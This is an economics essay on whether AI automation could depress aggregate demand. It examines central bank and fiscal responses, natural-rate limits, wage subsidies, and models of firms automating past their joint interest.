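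In the scenario, well-paid people who lose their jobs use their savings to keep up their spending for two or three quarters before cutting back. The young workers whose employment has weakened most so far have much less saved, so their spending would fall sooner if AI continues to displace them first.

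## Whether central banks and government budgets can replace the lost demand

Most of the estimates of lost demand hold interest rates and government budgets fixed, but a central bank that saw workers cutting back would lower its interest rate to encourage other people to spend more. The income that workers lose goes to owners. If owners save it, firms can borrow it to buy equipment and families can borrow it to buy homes, and a low enough interest rate should attract enough borrowers. A lower wage share would then change who buys the economy's output without reducing the total. This objection applies to any forecast of a slump, however many jobs AI takes.

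### The natural rate and the lower bound

The natural interest rate is the real interest rate (the rate minus expected inflation) at which the economy is at full employment. If the actual real rate is higher, spending is too weak to employ everyone who wants to work, and if it is lower, the economy overheats. Nobody can observe the natural rate, so economists infer it from output, inflation and interest rates. In *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), Sophia Cho and New York Fed president John Williams report estimates that the US natural rate was between 2.5 and 4 percent from 1970 to 2000 and has been about 1 percent in recent years.

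A central bank can't push its policy rate far below zero, because people can hold cash, which pays zero. But if people expect 2 percent inflation, a policy rate of zero is a real rate of −2 percent. A natural rate of 1 percent could therefore fall by about 3 points before the central bank could no longer match it.

### A boom that starts with lower wages

Fornaro and Wolf's model produces a 7 percent slump when the interest rate is fixed, but a boom when the central bank cuts rates enough to keep everyone employed. Lower rates give owners less reason to save and make it worthwhile for firms to build more capital.

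The boom starts with investment, because firms need more machines to take full advantage of automation. In the first year, the wage share falls from 60 to 58.5 percent, but the model's equations imply that output rises by only about 0.3 percent, since the new machines are not yet in place. Workers' income and consumption therefore fall by about 2 percent at first, even when the central bank fully replaces the lost demand. Output eventually rises by 10 percent, from 100 to 110, and workers receive 57 percent of it, or about 63, compared with 60 at the start.

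The model has no foreign trade, so domestic firms supply all the new equipment. If most of the equipment is imported, as Furman assumes for the US data center boom, investment replaces much less of the lost domestic demand and the central bank has to cut rates further. The boom also depends on how quickly firms can invest. Fornaro and Wolf find that if expanding fast is costly enough, the natural rate falls from the start instead of rising first.

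### Why inflation may rise first

Inflation is the first of the two limits that Fornaro and Wolf identify. In the first year of the boom, workers' income falls by about 2 percent even though everyone is employed, so real wages have to fall by that much. Employers rarely cut money wages, and if those stay the same, prices have to rise by about 2 percent.

Later, as firms add machines, output per worker grows faster than the wage share falls, so real wages can rise and inflation drops slightly below target. If the central bank does not accept the early inflation, it has to keep policy tight, and employment falls. The choice between early inflation and lower employment is harder with so-so technologies, which save little money.

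The size of the problem depends on the model's assumption that employment alone determines wage growth. If workers who fear for their jobs accept smaller raises even while unemployment is low, real wages can fall with less inflation.

Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the US Federal Reserve in 2026, previously took nearly the opposite view. He argued that AI would let the economy grow without worsening inflation, so the Fed might be able to lower rates, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026). Both views can be right at different times, since inflation also ends up lower in the model. They differ about the early years, when a slump would be most likely.

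US real wages have been rising recently, which doesn't fit the early phase of the model, so the inflation of 2026 must have another explanation.

### Interest rates in late 2026

Many Fed officials blame inflation on data center construction, which has raised demand for chips, electricity and copper, according to Rugaber. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. This is ordinary inflation from strong demand, and it would fade if the AI boom ended.

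The Fed raised its policy rate by a quarter point in September, to between 3.75 and 4 percent, and kept it there in October. The October *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (Warsh 2026) describes investment as strong and the jobs picture as "quite positive," but inflation as too high. In September, Warsh put August inflation at about 3.6 percent, against a target of 2 percent, and unemployment at about 4.1 percent. EconoTimes' *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance* (2026) reports that the minutes of the October meeting showed broad support for further rate increases.

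The European Central Bank is in a similar position. It raised rates in September, according to dpa-AFX's *ECB Holds Interest Rates Steady As Lagarde Decides To Leave* (2026). Euronews' *ECB holds rates at 2.5%* (2026) reports that inflation was nearly double the target in late October.

Several Fed officials also expect AI to raise the natural rate. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr 2026), Michael Barr argues that firms will borrow more to invest in AI and that households will save less if they expect higher wages. He had already raised his own long-run estimate slightly because of higher productivity. In November, Fed vice chair Philip Jefferson made a similar argument about investment, Rugaber reports. Rachel (2025) also lists AI among the forces that could raise the natural rate, but finds that it would probably take several such forces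 at once to return the rate to its pre-2008 level.

The argument about investment is consistent with the first phase of Fornaro and Wolf's boom. The argument about households is weaker if AI lowers the wage share quickly, because people who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to save more.

Barr also warns that monetary policy can't fix structural unemployment, which arises when the economy no longer needs certain kinds of work, and that officials may struggle to distinguish it from weak demand. One scenario Warsh outlined in November shows the difficulty. Growth stays above average while automation raises unemployment above its full-employment level, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). Falling inflation would normally indicate that demand was too weak. But if automation raised prices at first, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model,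 that signal would be missing, and a central bank might leave rates too high.

### How far the natural rate could fall

The second limit appears after the investment boom. Workers then have a smaller share of income and owners save much of theirs, so the natural rate, the interest rate needed for full employment, falls. Solving Fornaro and Wolf's equations for the new long-run position gives a drop of about 0.8 percentage points.

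In their example, this fall leaves the central bank with no room to cut rates, because the real return on safe bonds starts at 0.5 percent and can't go below zero. Output then stays below potential, and weak sales discourage investment, which lowers potential output too. With a natural rate of 1 percent and expected inflation of 2 percent, the US has about 3 points of room instead of half a point, so the same fall would leave its policy rate well above the lower bound.

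Cho and Williams provide some evidence on the size of the link. The US labor share and the estimated natural rate declined together after 2000. Their statistical tests indicate a stable long-run relationship between the two, which they write as

trend labor share (in logarithms) = 0.044 × natural rate + constant

At a labor share of 60 percent, a natural rate one point lower goes with a labor share about 2.5 points lower. The actual labor share closes about 22 percent of its gap from the trend each quarter. The result holds with a time trend added or with data ending in 2005, so it does not merely reflect that both series trend downward.

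In their equation, the labor share depends on the natural rate, whereas in Fornaro and Wolf's model the natural rate depends on the labor share. The correlation is consistent with both, and a third factor such as slower growth or longer lives could lower both variables. The table nevertheless uses the correlation to estimate the natural rate from the labor share, as a rough check on Fornaro and Wolf's model. All figures are in percentage points.

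| Fall in the wage share | Fall in the natural rate, Fornaro and Wolf's equations | Fall in the natural rate, Cho and Williams' correlation | Room left, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | About 2 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 0.7 or none |

A three-point fall in the wage share would not by itself push US interest rates to the lower bound, but a ten-point fall, as in the Citrini scenario, might. A fall that large is far outside the historical experience behind either estimate. AI could also break the historical pattern. Cho and Williams expect faster trend growth to raise both the labor share and the natural rate, but automation could raise growth while lowering the labor share.

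The first row may also look too reassuring. The Fed cut its rate by about five points in the recession that began in 2007. With a natural rate of 1 percent and inflation at its 2 percent target, the policy rate would normally be about 3 percent, so the Fed could not repeat a five-point cut even without AI. Losing another point of room to cut would leave it less able to respond to a fall in share prices or a banking crisis. Central banks can buy bonds once the policy rate reaches zero, but the effect is less predictable than that of a rate cut.

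Rate cuts may also be too weak or too slow. Suppose a one-point cut raises output by 0.5 percent after a year or two. It would then take a two-point cut to replace a 1 percent loss of demand, the middle estimate for a three-point fall in the wage share. Replacing the 2.8 percent loss in the US simulation would take a cut of more than five points, which is more than the Fed has room to make. In either case, the worst of a sudden displacement could be over before the cuts took full effect.

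### Easier money and the labor share

A rate cut can restore spending without restoring the wage share, and may temporarily lower the wage share. The evidence comes from *The Link Between Monetary Policy and the Labor Share* (Badinger, Glocker and Schiman-Vukan, 2026), which studied unexpected decisions by the European Central Bank between 1999 and 2019.

The researchers wanted changes in interest rates that were not simply responses to the economy. They used market movements around the bank's announcements to pick six quarters with large surprises in a consistent direction, three toward tighter policy and three toward easier policy. In March 2003, for example, investors expected a half-point cut and got a quarter-point cut, which counts as tightening. The researchers then kept only the versions of their VAR in which monetary policy moved in the right direction in all six quarters.

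After a surprise monetary tightening, output falls by more than hours worked, so output per hour declines. Prices also fall by more than money wages, so real hourly pay rises. Together these changes temporarily raise the labor share. Badinger and colleagues find this pattern in all the founding members of the euro area, most clearly in manufacturing. They note that Cantore and coauthors had earlier found the same rise in the labor share in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia.

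The method assumes that easing and tightening have equal and opposite effects, so it implies that a rate cut temporarily lowers the labor share. Workers as a group can still gain, because more of them have jobs and they work more hours. But a central bank that cuts rates to fight an AI slump should not expect the labor share to rise, even if the cuts work.

Tight money raises the wage share and reduces output at the same time, so economists who leave monetary policy out of a study of demand regimes may wrongly attribute the lost output to the higher wage share. This could help explain why Cauvel and Kim found a short-lived profit-led effect in US data only when they left out fiscal and monetary policy.

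### What government budgets do automatically

Government budgets support spending without new laws, because people who lose their jobs stop paying income tax and may claim unemployment benefits. Economists call these effects automatic stabilizers.

If AI displaces 5 percent of the wage bill and nobody finds other work in the first year, workers lose pay worth 3 percent of GDP. By the earlier estimate, consumption falls by 1.2 percent of GDP. Benefits that replace half of lost pay for six months would add 0.75 percent of GDP to workers' incomes. At the US estimate of 58 cents of spending per dollar of wages, they would restore about 0.4 percent of GDP, or roughly a third of the lost consumption. Workers would also pay less income tax, which needs no separate correction here because the US estimate already relates consumption to wages before tax, but it does make the multiplier smaller.

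Unemployment insurance suits a short recession better than a permanent loss of occupations. Most US states pay benefits for at most 26 weeks, and caps on those benefits leave well-paid office workers with much less than half their salary. Graduates who never get a first job usually can't claim at all, and young workers have fared worst so far. Benefits in much of western Europe last longer, which would give displaced workers more time to find other jobs before they have to cut their spending sharply.

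AI would also reduce the tax revenue that pays for this support. American employers and employees together pay 15.3 percent of most wages for Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health programs for older people. If wages worth 3 percent of GDP became profits, those programs could lose nearly 0.5 percent of GDP a year. Taxes on the extra profits would replace part of the lost revenue, but most of that money would go to other parts of the budget.

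Governments can borrow to cover the shortfall, which is part of how the stabilizers work in a slump. But they might instead raise taxes or cut spending to balance their budgets, which would reduce demand again. This could happen even without a recession. If GDP kept growing while wages fell behind, tax revenue from labor would weaken, but a finance ministry might see no reason to run a larger deficit.

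### Subsidies for employment

Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or cuts in labor taxes because these work against both of the limits on monetary policy. In their model, the government pays a fraction s of every firm's wage bill and collects the money from owners through a fixed tax that doesn't depend on their decisions. Hiring a worker at wage w then costs the firm (1 − s) w, while the worker still receives w. Workers' share of income becomes

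workers' share = share of tasks that people do / (1 − s)

If automation reduces the share of tasks that people do from 60 to 57 percent, a 5 percent wage subsidy brings workers' income back to 60 percent of output. The subsidy costs 3 percent of output, the same amount that automation moved to owners.

The subsidy reduces inflation because it lowers firms' costs. At full employment and with money wages fixed, prices in the model are proportional to (1 − s), so a subsidy of a little over 2 percent would cancel the first year's inflation. Real wages would not have to fall, even though each worker had become more expensive relative to what the firm could sell. General spending increases also support demand, but they do not reduce the cost of labor.

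While the economy is at full employment, the extra spending by workers forces the central bank to raise interest rates, which reduces investment. Once rates have reached the lower bound, the extra spending encourages firms to invest by bringing them more customers. A permanent subsidy of the same size would therefore slow the early boom and help most later.

A wage subsidy would cost more and be less well targeted than the model suggests. A subsidy on the whole wage bill goes mostly to jobs that AI doesn't threaten. Limiting it to new hires or younger workers would cost less, but firms might replace workers who don't qualify with workers who do. Fornaro and Wolf also assume the subsidy is too small to change firms' decisions to automate. A larger one would slow automation and reduce the productivity gain.

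They assume that competition forces firms to pass on lower costs. US businesses raised prices faster than unit labor costs in the year to late 2026, so firms might keep part of a subsidy as profit. Cutting the payroll taxes that employees pay would put money directly into workers' hands, but would lower firms' costs only if pay rose more slowly as a result. A government therefore has more reason to cut the employer's part if it is worried about inflation, and the employee's part if it is worried only about demand. Either cut would add to the loss of payroll-tax revenue unless the government raised another tax.

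### Which economies have the most room

The US has more room to cut interest rates than the euro area because its policy rate is almost 4 percent, compared with 2.5 percent. High inflation limits cuts in both for now. A slump in demand would normally lower inflation and allow cuts, but an early rise in prices caused by automation could delay them.

Euro-area countries also share a single interest rate. If AI displaced workers much faster in Ireland than in Italy, the European Central Bank could not cut rates for Ireland alone. National budgets would have to make up the difference, and the countries vary widely in how easily they can borrow. Germany's public debt is about two-thirds of its GDP, whereas Italy's is well above its GDP. Outside the euro, Denmark and Sweden have fairly generous unemployment insurance, and their debts of only around a third of GDP give them some of the most budgetary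 room in Europe. But in small countries like these, a larger share of any extra spending goes to imports.

US public debt exceeds a year's GDP, but the country borrows in its own currency from investors around the world, so it can probably afford a temporary response to a three-point fall in the wage share. Because its benefits are short and limited, more of that response depends on Congress acting in time. Japan owes more than twice its GDP and had policy rates at or near zero for most of the years from 1999 to 2024, so it has less room than most countries if rates have to fall again.

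Government borrowing can create some room for monetary policy, because larger deficits absorb savings and may raise the natural rate, moving it away from the lower bound. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a disagreement among US policymakers about whether fiscal policy is pushing the natural rate up or down. Some say deficits are raising it, while Stephen Miran, then a Fed governor, argued in 2025 that tariffs and other recent measures were lowering it. If deficits raise the natural rate, they also make existing debt more expensive to refinance, which matters most for the governments that owe the most.

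## Why competing firms may automate more than is good for them jointly

If interest rates and government budgets replaced only part of the lost demand, firms could still limit the damage by laying off fewer people. The fourth premise of the argument about AI is that firms acting alone won't do this. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas support this premise with a model in which layoffs create a demand externality, meaning a loss of sales that a firm causes other firms but ignores in its own decision.

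### The model

Suppose a sector has N identical firms, and at first people do every task for a wage of w per task. AI can do any task at a cost of c, so automating a task saves s = w − c before integration costs. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so each further task costs more to integrate. A firm's automation rate is the fraction of its tasks that it automates, and its integration costs, averaged over all its tasks, are k × rate²/2.

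Each automated task costs one worker a job. The income replacement rate here counts transfers as well as pay from new jobs. Workers spend a fixed share of their income on the sector's products. Owners spend none of theirs there in the basic version. For each automated task, the sector therefore loses sales of

l = share of income spent in the sector × (1 − income replacement rate) × wage

The firms divide the sector's revenue equally. Compared with a world without AI, a firm gains the following per task position:

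gain = s × own rate − l × average rate − k × own rate²/2

A firm's own rate makes up only 1/N of the average, so automating one more task lowers its own revenue by l/N and its rivals' revenue by the rest of l. The firm keeps automating until the saving on the next task no longer covers the integration cost plus its own share of the lost sales. This gives

rate each firm chooses = (s − l/N)/k

If the firms chose a common rate to maximize their joint profit, they would count the whole loss:

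rate that is best for all firms = (s − l)/k

Neither rate can go below zero or above 100 percent. Between those limits, the gap between them is l(1 − 1/N)/k.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with seven firms, a wage of 1 and an AI cost of 0.3, so automating a task saves 0.7. Workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30 percent of lost pay, so each automated task reduces spending in the sector by l = 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. Each firm bears a seventh of that loss, or 0.05. With k = 1, every firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although 35 percent would maximize their joint profit.

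At 35 percent automation, each firm gains 0.061 per task position. At 65 percent it gains only 0.016, so firms lose nearly three-quarters of what they could have earned from AI. Workers' income per task position, including what they recover elsewhere, also falls, from 1 without AI to 0.755 at 35 percent automation and 0.545 at 65 percent.

The firms in this example are still slightly better off than they would be without AI, but that depends on the replacement rate, the share of their pay that displaced workers recover. If workers recovered only 20 percent, firms would automate 64 percent of tasks, and each firm would be 0.014 per task position worse off than without AI.

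### Why more competition widens the gap

A monopolist loses every sale that its layoffs cost the sector, so it chooses the rate that is best for the sector's profits. Each additional rival makes a firm's own share of the loss smaller. With the other values unchanged, the results are:

| Number of firms | Rate each firm chooses | Gain per task position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 |
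| 7 | 65% | 0.016 |
| 20 | 68.3% | 0.006 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 |

The first competitor alone opens half of the maximum gap. With very many firms, competition wipes out the whole gain.

Market power within an industry is little protection against a fall in demand across the economy. The monopolist in the table limits its automation because its workers spend half their income on its products, and no real company sells so much of what its workers buy. Suppose a country had a single insurer whose staff spent 3 percent of their income on insurance. With the other values unchanged, l would be 0.021 and the insurer would automate 68 percent of its tasks. Most of the lost spending would have gone to supermarkets, landlords and restaurants. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that a one-sector model understates the problem, since layoffs in one sector reduce spending in all the others.

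### Why talking would not help

Suppose that each of the seven firms could choose only between the two rates. One firm's gain per task position would then depend on its own choice and on that of its six rivals:

| This firm's rate | Rivals automate 35% | Rivals automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.061 | −0.029 |
| 65% | 0.106 | 0.016 |

Each of the seven firms gains 0.045 by automating more, whatever its rivals do. They therefore all automate more, and each ends up with 0.016 instead of the 0.061 it could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off.

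A chief executive who correctly predicts that mass layoffs will shrink the market still does better by joining in. An agreement to hold back would also be fragile, because each firm would gain by breaking it. If three of the seven firms formed a coalition, they would take three-sevenths of the lost sales into account and automate 55 percent of their tasks. The other four would still automate 65 percent and would benefit from the coalition's restraint.

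Firms that deal with each other year after year can sometimes sustain such agreements by punishing firms that break them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt this would work with automation, because rivals can't easily observe how much a firm has automated. Much of the investment is also irreversible, so punishing the firm later would not bring back the jobs.

In a coordination failure, by contrast, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes one among local service firms such as law offices and design studios. These firms can pay for AI by usage and cut their staff, or keep a full team that works with AI. The team costs more in wages but earns more from each additional customer because people can customize and check the work.

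To see how this can produce two outcomes, suppose for illustration that a full team adds 100 to a firm's wage bill and earns the firm an extra 20 cents for each dollar of local demand per firm. Workers spend 80 percent of their wages locally. If all firms keep their teams, demand is 530 per firm and a team brings in an extra 106, which is more than it costs. If all firms automate, demand falls by 80 to 450 and a team would bring in only 90, so each firm does better to automate. Either outcome can last, since no firm gains by switching alone. Firms that expected the others to keep their teams would keep theirs too, so a credible public commitment might be enough to avoid the bad outcome, in which all firms automate.

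Which problem firms face probably depends on how autonomous the AI is. In a numerical illustration, Banerjee and Wang find that keeping the team is the only stable choice when AI needs a lot of supervision. When AI is more autonomous, keeping the team and automating are both stable, and when it is more autonomous still, automating is the better choice whatever other firms do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas study this last case. In their basic model, a coordination failure can't occur because a rival's layoffs reduce a firm's revenue by the same amount whether or not that firm has automated.

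### When full automation is best for the firms

The gap between the two rates can also disappear without a monopoly. If integration costs nothing, every task yields the same saving, so a firm automates either everything or nothing. It automates everything if s is greater than l/N, and this reduces joint profits only if s is less than l. In the seven-firm example, s is 0.7 and l is 0.35, so without integration costs, full automation would also be best for the firms jointly.

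With the same workers, automation leaves the firms jointly worse off only if AI costs more than 65 percent of the wage. Suppose it costs 80 percent. Automating a task then saves a firm 0.2 of the wage and reduces its own sales by only 0.05, so all seven firms automate everything. Once they all have, each has saved 0.2 per task but lost 0.35 in sales, which leaves it 0.15 worse off. AI that saves this little is a clear case of a so-so technology, and when integration is easy, it is a greater risk to owners than AI that saves much more.

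Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that full automation would maximize profits once AI could replace most labor very cheaply. They see the remaining problem as one of distribution, because workers' wages would have gone to owners, and they would address it by redistributing profits rather than taxing automation.

Their reason is that the saving per task can grow without limit, while the lost demand can't. But in their own equations, the saving can't exceed the wage, so full automation is jointly best only if integration is cheap as well as AI. With free AI and an integration cost of k = 1, firms would automate 95 percent of tasks when 65 percent would be best for joint profits. Full automation would become jointly best only if k fell to 0.65 or less. Companies that have to rebuild their records and procedures before AI can use them could therefore keep automating more than is jointly best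 long after AI had become almost free.

### Lower prices or lost output

Firms in this model always produce the same amount and sell it at whatever price clears the market, so weaker demand lowers the price instead of leaving machines idle. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration also includes 10 units of spending that do not depend on the sector's wages. With those figures, raising automation from zero to 65 percent lowers the price by about 12 percent.

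Part of what firms lose is therefore a gain for their customers. Displaced workers are still worse off, because workers' income falls by 45 percent, far more than the price does, but a retired customer with a fixed pension gains. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count profits and wages but not what customers save, so they go too far in calling excessive automation a deadweight loss, meaning waste that benefits nobody. Competition lowers joint profits in most markets, and economists usually count the lower prices as a benefit.

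The omission matters even more when AI also raises output. Suppose an automated task produces 20 percent more than one done by a person. Each firm then has a further reason to automate, since it hopes to take sales from its rivals. In the seven-firm example, the automation rate firms choose rises from 65 to about 89 percent. The rate that maximizes joint profit stays at 35 percent, because the firms can't all take sales from one another. Every firm ends up worse off than without AI, but customers get about 18 percent more goods and spend 16 percent less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates such gains, and they don't claim that better AI reduces welfare overall.

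Output slumps only if prices adjust slowly, which is a reasonable assumption for a year or two. If prices don't fall when customers have less to spend, firms sell fewer goods, and each firm's layoffs still hurt mainly other firms. The externality would probably remain with slow-adjusting prices, but the model doesn't show how large it would be.

### Does the lost spending come back?

Money that leaves one sector may return through another. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer several versions of this objection.

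Owners could spend what workers no longer do. The reply is that wealthy owners save additional income or spend it on luxuries. Mass-market firms could then start selling luxuries, but their factories, brands and distribution networks suit their existing customers, and changing them takes years. Displaced workers could find new jobs, but the externality disappears only if they recover all of their lost pay, and in past episodes many had large and lasting losses. (If new jobs paid more than the old ones, the externality would change sign and firms would automate too little.)

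Wages could also fall, which would give firms less reason to automate. In the seven-firm example, a drop in the wage from 1 to 0.8 lowers the automation rate firms choose from 65 to 46 percent and the jointly best rate from 35 to 22 percent, so the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 24. It closes completely only if the wages of people who keep their jobs fall close to 0.3, the cost of the AI.

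The replies about luxuries show why supermarkets would lose customers, but they don't show that total spending would fall. A dollar spent on yachts instead of groceries still pays somebody to build yachts. Total spending falls only if owners save part of their gains and nobody borrows those savings to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that if interest rates could fall freely, that would solve the problem and a corrective tax would have no justification. They think the externality does real damage when interest rates can't fall far enough or when displaced workers can't borrow. The fourth premise of the argument about AI therefore depends partly on the third, that policy and other spending do not make up the loss.

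It also depends on the second premise. Suppose owners spend a fraction h of their savings from automation in the sector. Without integration costs, each automated task then reduces spending directly by

l − h × s

This is positive if workers would have spent more of the lost wages than owners spend of the savings, which is close to the condition for wage-led domestic demand. Onaran and Galanis estimate that in the US, 58 cents of a dollar of wages is spent, compared with 15 cents of a dollar of profits. With these estimates, l is 0.41 and owners return about 0.11, so spending drops by 0.30 per task. If the result were negative, one firm's automation would bring its rivals more customers.

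The model leaves out investment, which would also matter here. In the structural estimates, investment offset much of the lost consumption in several European countries but not in the US, so the demand externality is probably larger in the US than in much of Europe.

Integration costs limit how much owners' spending can make up for the demand lost to layoffs. Firms automate until the last task saves them almost nothing, so automating that task gives owners almost nothing extra to spend, but the worker it displaces cuts back as much as the first one did. If owners in the seven-firm example spent half their profits in the sector, the first layoffs would leave demand unchanged and later ones would reduce it. Firms would still automate 61 percent of their tasks, although 35 percent would be best for them jointly. This calculation probably exaggerates the problem because it treats integration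 costs as money that disappears, whereas the engineers who install the AI would spend part of their pay.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) reports mixed results from a model in which prices and interest rates do adjust. It compares long-run outcomes in an economy where all markets clear, so output can't fall merely for lack of buyers. Consumption still falls in a scenario where AI makes existing equipment obsolete and pushes workers into less skilled jobs, and the profits from AI go to few domestic owners. Consumption rises when productivity gains are larger and more households share in the profits. Changing only the assumption about skills, so that AI helps workers move into more skilled jobs, also raises consumption substantially.

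Bayraktar's rough comparison with US data puts the economy near the boundary between the two scenarios. An earlier version of the paper was titled *The Demand Externality of Automation*. In the July 2026 version, Bayraktar drops that title and states that the paper's comparison between firms' choices and a policymaker's target has "no efficiency content." The paper therefore gives no independent support to the claim that firms automate too much, though it does show that consumption could fall for other reasons.

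### Workers who cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) finds excessive automation even without weak demand or competing firms. When a machine takes over an occupation, its workers' wages fall. They can move to another occupation, but chances to move come slowly, some workers spend time unemployed or retraining, and their old skills are worth less in the new job. Their income drops, then partly recovers. They would like to borrow against that recovery, but lenders refuse, and most own few shares they could sell.

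A firm decides how much to automate by comparing the cost now with later profits, discounted at the market interest rate. At the margin the two are equal, so automating slightly less costs the firm almost nothing but raises the wages of the affected workers in the early years, when an extra dollar is worth more to them than the market interest rate implies. Firms have no reason to consider this, and a monopolist would ignore it too. The government could solve the problem with generous enough transfers, but Beraja and Zorzi assume that it can't fully solve it this way.

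They then fitted a more detailed model to the US economy, including the change in wages across occupations since 1980. In the model, half of the automation takes place within 16 years if the government doesn't intervene. The best policy extends this to 22 years by taxing automation at about 5 percent at first, rising to 7 percent over a decade and falling to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption. Other current workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent, which leaves an overall welfare gain of 0.20 percent.

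This argument for slowing automation is sounder than the one based on lost sales, because it holds even when the economy sells everything it produces. The overall gain is modest, though, and was calculated for a much slower transition than the one people fear from AI. If AI displaced workers within a few years, more of them would run out of savings before finding other work, and slowing automation could have a larger benefit.

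Automation may also affect how people learn. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, model an economy in which workers gain skill through the tasks they perform and some later become managers. A firm that gives its junior tasks to AI saves on wages immediately. But if most of the people it would have trained would have left for other firms, much of the loss falls on those firms years later, when they have fewer experienced managers to hire.

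## Whether weak demand slows or speeds the adoption of AI

In the Citrini Research scenario, companies that lose sales respond by automating more, which reduces sales further. By the earlier calculation, this loop would sustain itself in the US only if each 1 percent fall in GDP led firms to automate another 2.6 percent of the wage bill. If a slump made firms put off AI instead, demand would fall less. There are good reasons to expect either response, and a slump may affect the use of existing AI differently from the building of capacity to run more of it.

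### When a new technology needs enough customers

The classic argument that weak demand can block a new technology concerns poor countries. The economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan suggested in 1943 that a country might fail to industrialize because no factory could find enough customers until other factories were paying wages. *Industrialization and the Big Push* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) turned this idea into a formal model. In it, small workshops make everything at first. Each worker earns 1 and makes one unit, which sells for 1. A factory needs some workers for overhead, but each of its other workers makes more than one unit. It also has to pay more, because people dislike factory work.

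Suppose each industry has 100 workers. A factory needs 20 people for overhead, its other workers make two units each, and it pays a wage of 1.5.

| | Only one industry builds a factory | Every industry builds one |
|---|---|---|
| Factory's sales | 100 | 160 |
| Wages it pays | 105 | 150 |
| Profit | −5 | +10 |

If only one industry builds a factory, it can sell only 100 units because customers' incomes are still low. The factory needs 70 workers and loses money. If every industry builds one, incomes rise enough for each factory to sell 160 units at a profit. The economy can stay with no factories or with one in every industry, since nobody wants to build alone or to close once everyone has built.

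The lone factory loses 5 but pays its workers 35 more than the workshops did, so it increases other industries' sales. Without the higher wages, a loss-making factory would reduce those sales, and Murphy and colleagues show that only one outcome would be possible.

When AI replaces workers, they lose wages and spend less, so one firm's adoption can make adoption less worthwhile for the next. Suppose an AI system costs a firm $18 a year to maintain and saves 20 cents on each dollar of sales. A firm with sales of $100 would save $20, so it adopts the system. But suppose sales would fall to $85 if every firm adopted it. The saving would then be only $17, less than the cost. In this example, weak demand would stop adoption at about two-thirds of firms, but only after sales had fallen to $90.

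Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call their result the mirror image of the big push, but weak demand does not slow automation in this way in their basic model. Each firm always produces the same amount, so it has just as many tasks to automate when demand is weak.

Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, worked out when a situation of this kind can have two outcomes. What matters is how much one firm changes its own action when all the others change theirs. Two outcomes are possible only if, over some range, a firm responds at least one for one. A weaker positive response still enlarges any shock, by a factor of

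1 / (1 − response)

Suppose AI becomes cheaper, and each firm would automate 30 more tasks if the others did nothing. If each firm also automates half a task more for every extra task its average competitor automates, they all end up automating 60 more. If each firm instead automates half a task fewer, as might happen when lost sales make AI less worthwhile, they all end up automating only 20 more.

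### Salaries can be the larger fixed cost

Many firms pay for AI by the task or by the month, so they need to invest little upfront. Their employees may then be the larger fixed cost, in which case weak demand favors AI. Suppose an insurer has a small team that handles claims, costs 100 a week and is hard to shrink, while AI would cost 1.10 per claim. At 100 claims a week, AI would cost 110, so the team is cheaper. If claims fall to 80, AI would cost 88 while the team still costs 100, which gives the insurer a reason to replace the team.

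Banerjee and Wang's coordination failure among service firms has the same cause. A full team covers its cost only when there are enough customers. In *Coordinating business cycles* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2025), firms likewise want to produce more when others do, so the economy can have more than one possible level of activity.

Weak demand may also slow adoption by lowering wages. Servaas Storm and Ro Naastepad have argued that slow wage growth holds back productivity because it gives firms less reason to save labor. The size of this effect depends on the price of AI. If AI costs 70 percent of a worker's wage, a 10 percent pay cut reduces the saving from 30 to 20 percent of the old wage. If AI costs 10 percent of the wage, the same cut reduces the saving only from 90 to 80 percent. Employers also rarely cut money wages, so the effect would be weak in the first year or two of a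 slump.

When the interest rate is fixed in Fornaro and Wolf's model, employment falls but the real wage of people who keep their jobs rises by about 1 percent, so wages don't slow automation. With the model's parameter values, machines cost about 23 percent less per task than workers before the slump, and firms continue to automate everything they can. A firm that automates can cut its price and sell about 21 percent more units despite the slump, while firms that don't change their methods sell 7 or 8 percent fewer.

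Investment does not rise in this case, so firms spread the same stock of machines over 43 percent of tasks instead of 40 percent. The use of automation can therefore grow in a slump without additional machines.

### Building capacity for customers who may not come

Data center construction is much more sensitive to sales than the use of AI is. Onaran and Galanis found that investment responds strongly to output in every country they studied, and arithmetic helps to explain why. Suppose an AI provider runs 100 data centers and replaces 15 of them each year. If it expects use to grow by 20 percent, it builds 35. If it lowers its forecast to 10 percent, it builds 25, so construction falls by almost a third while use is still growing.

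Murphy and colleagues used a railroad as their example of this kind of investment. It costs a lot to build and, in their model, nothing to run. Factories need the railroad to reach their customers, and the railroad needs enough factories to cover its cost. Its owners have to build before they know how many factories will open. If too few do, the owners are left with what the paper calls a "white elephant," so they may not build even if everyone would gain from the railroad. One very large source of demand can solve the problem, as coffee did for Colombia's railroads in the 1880s.

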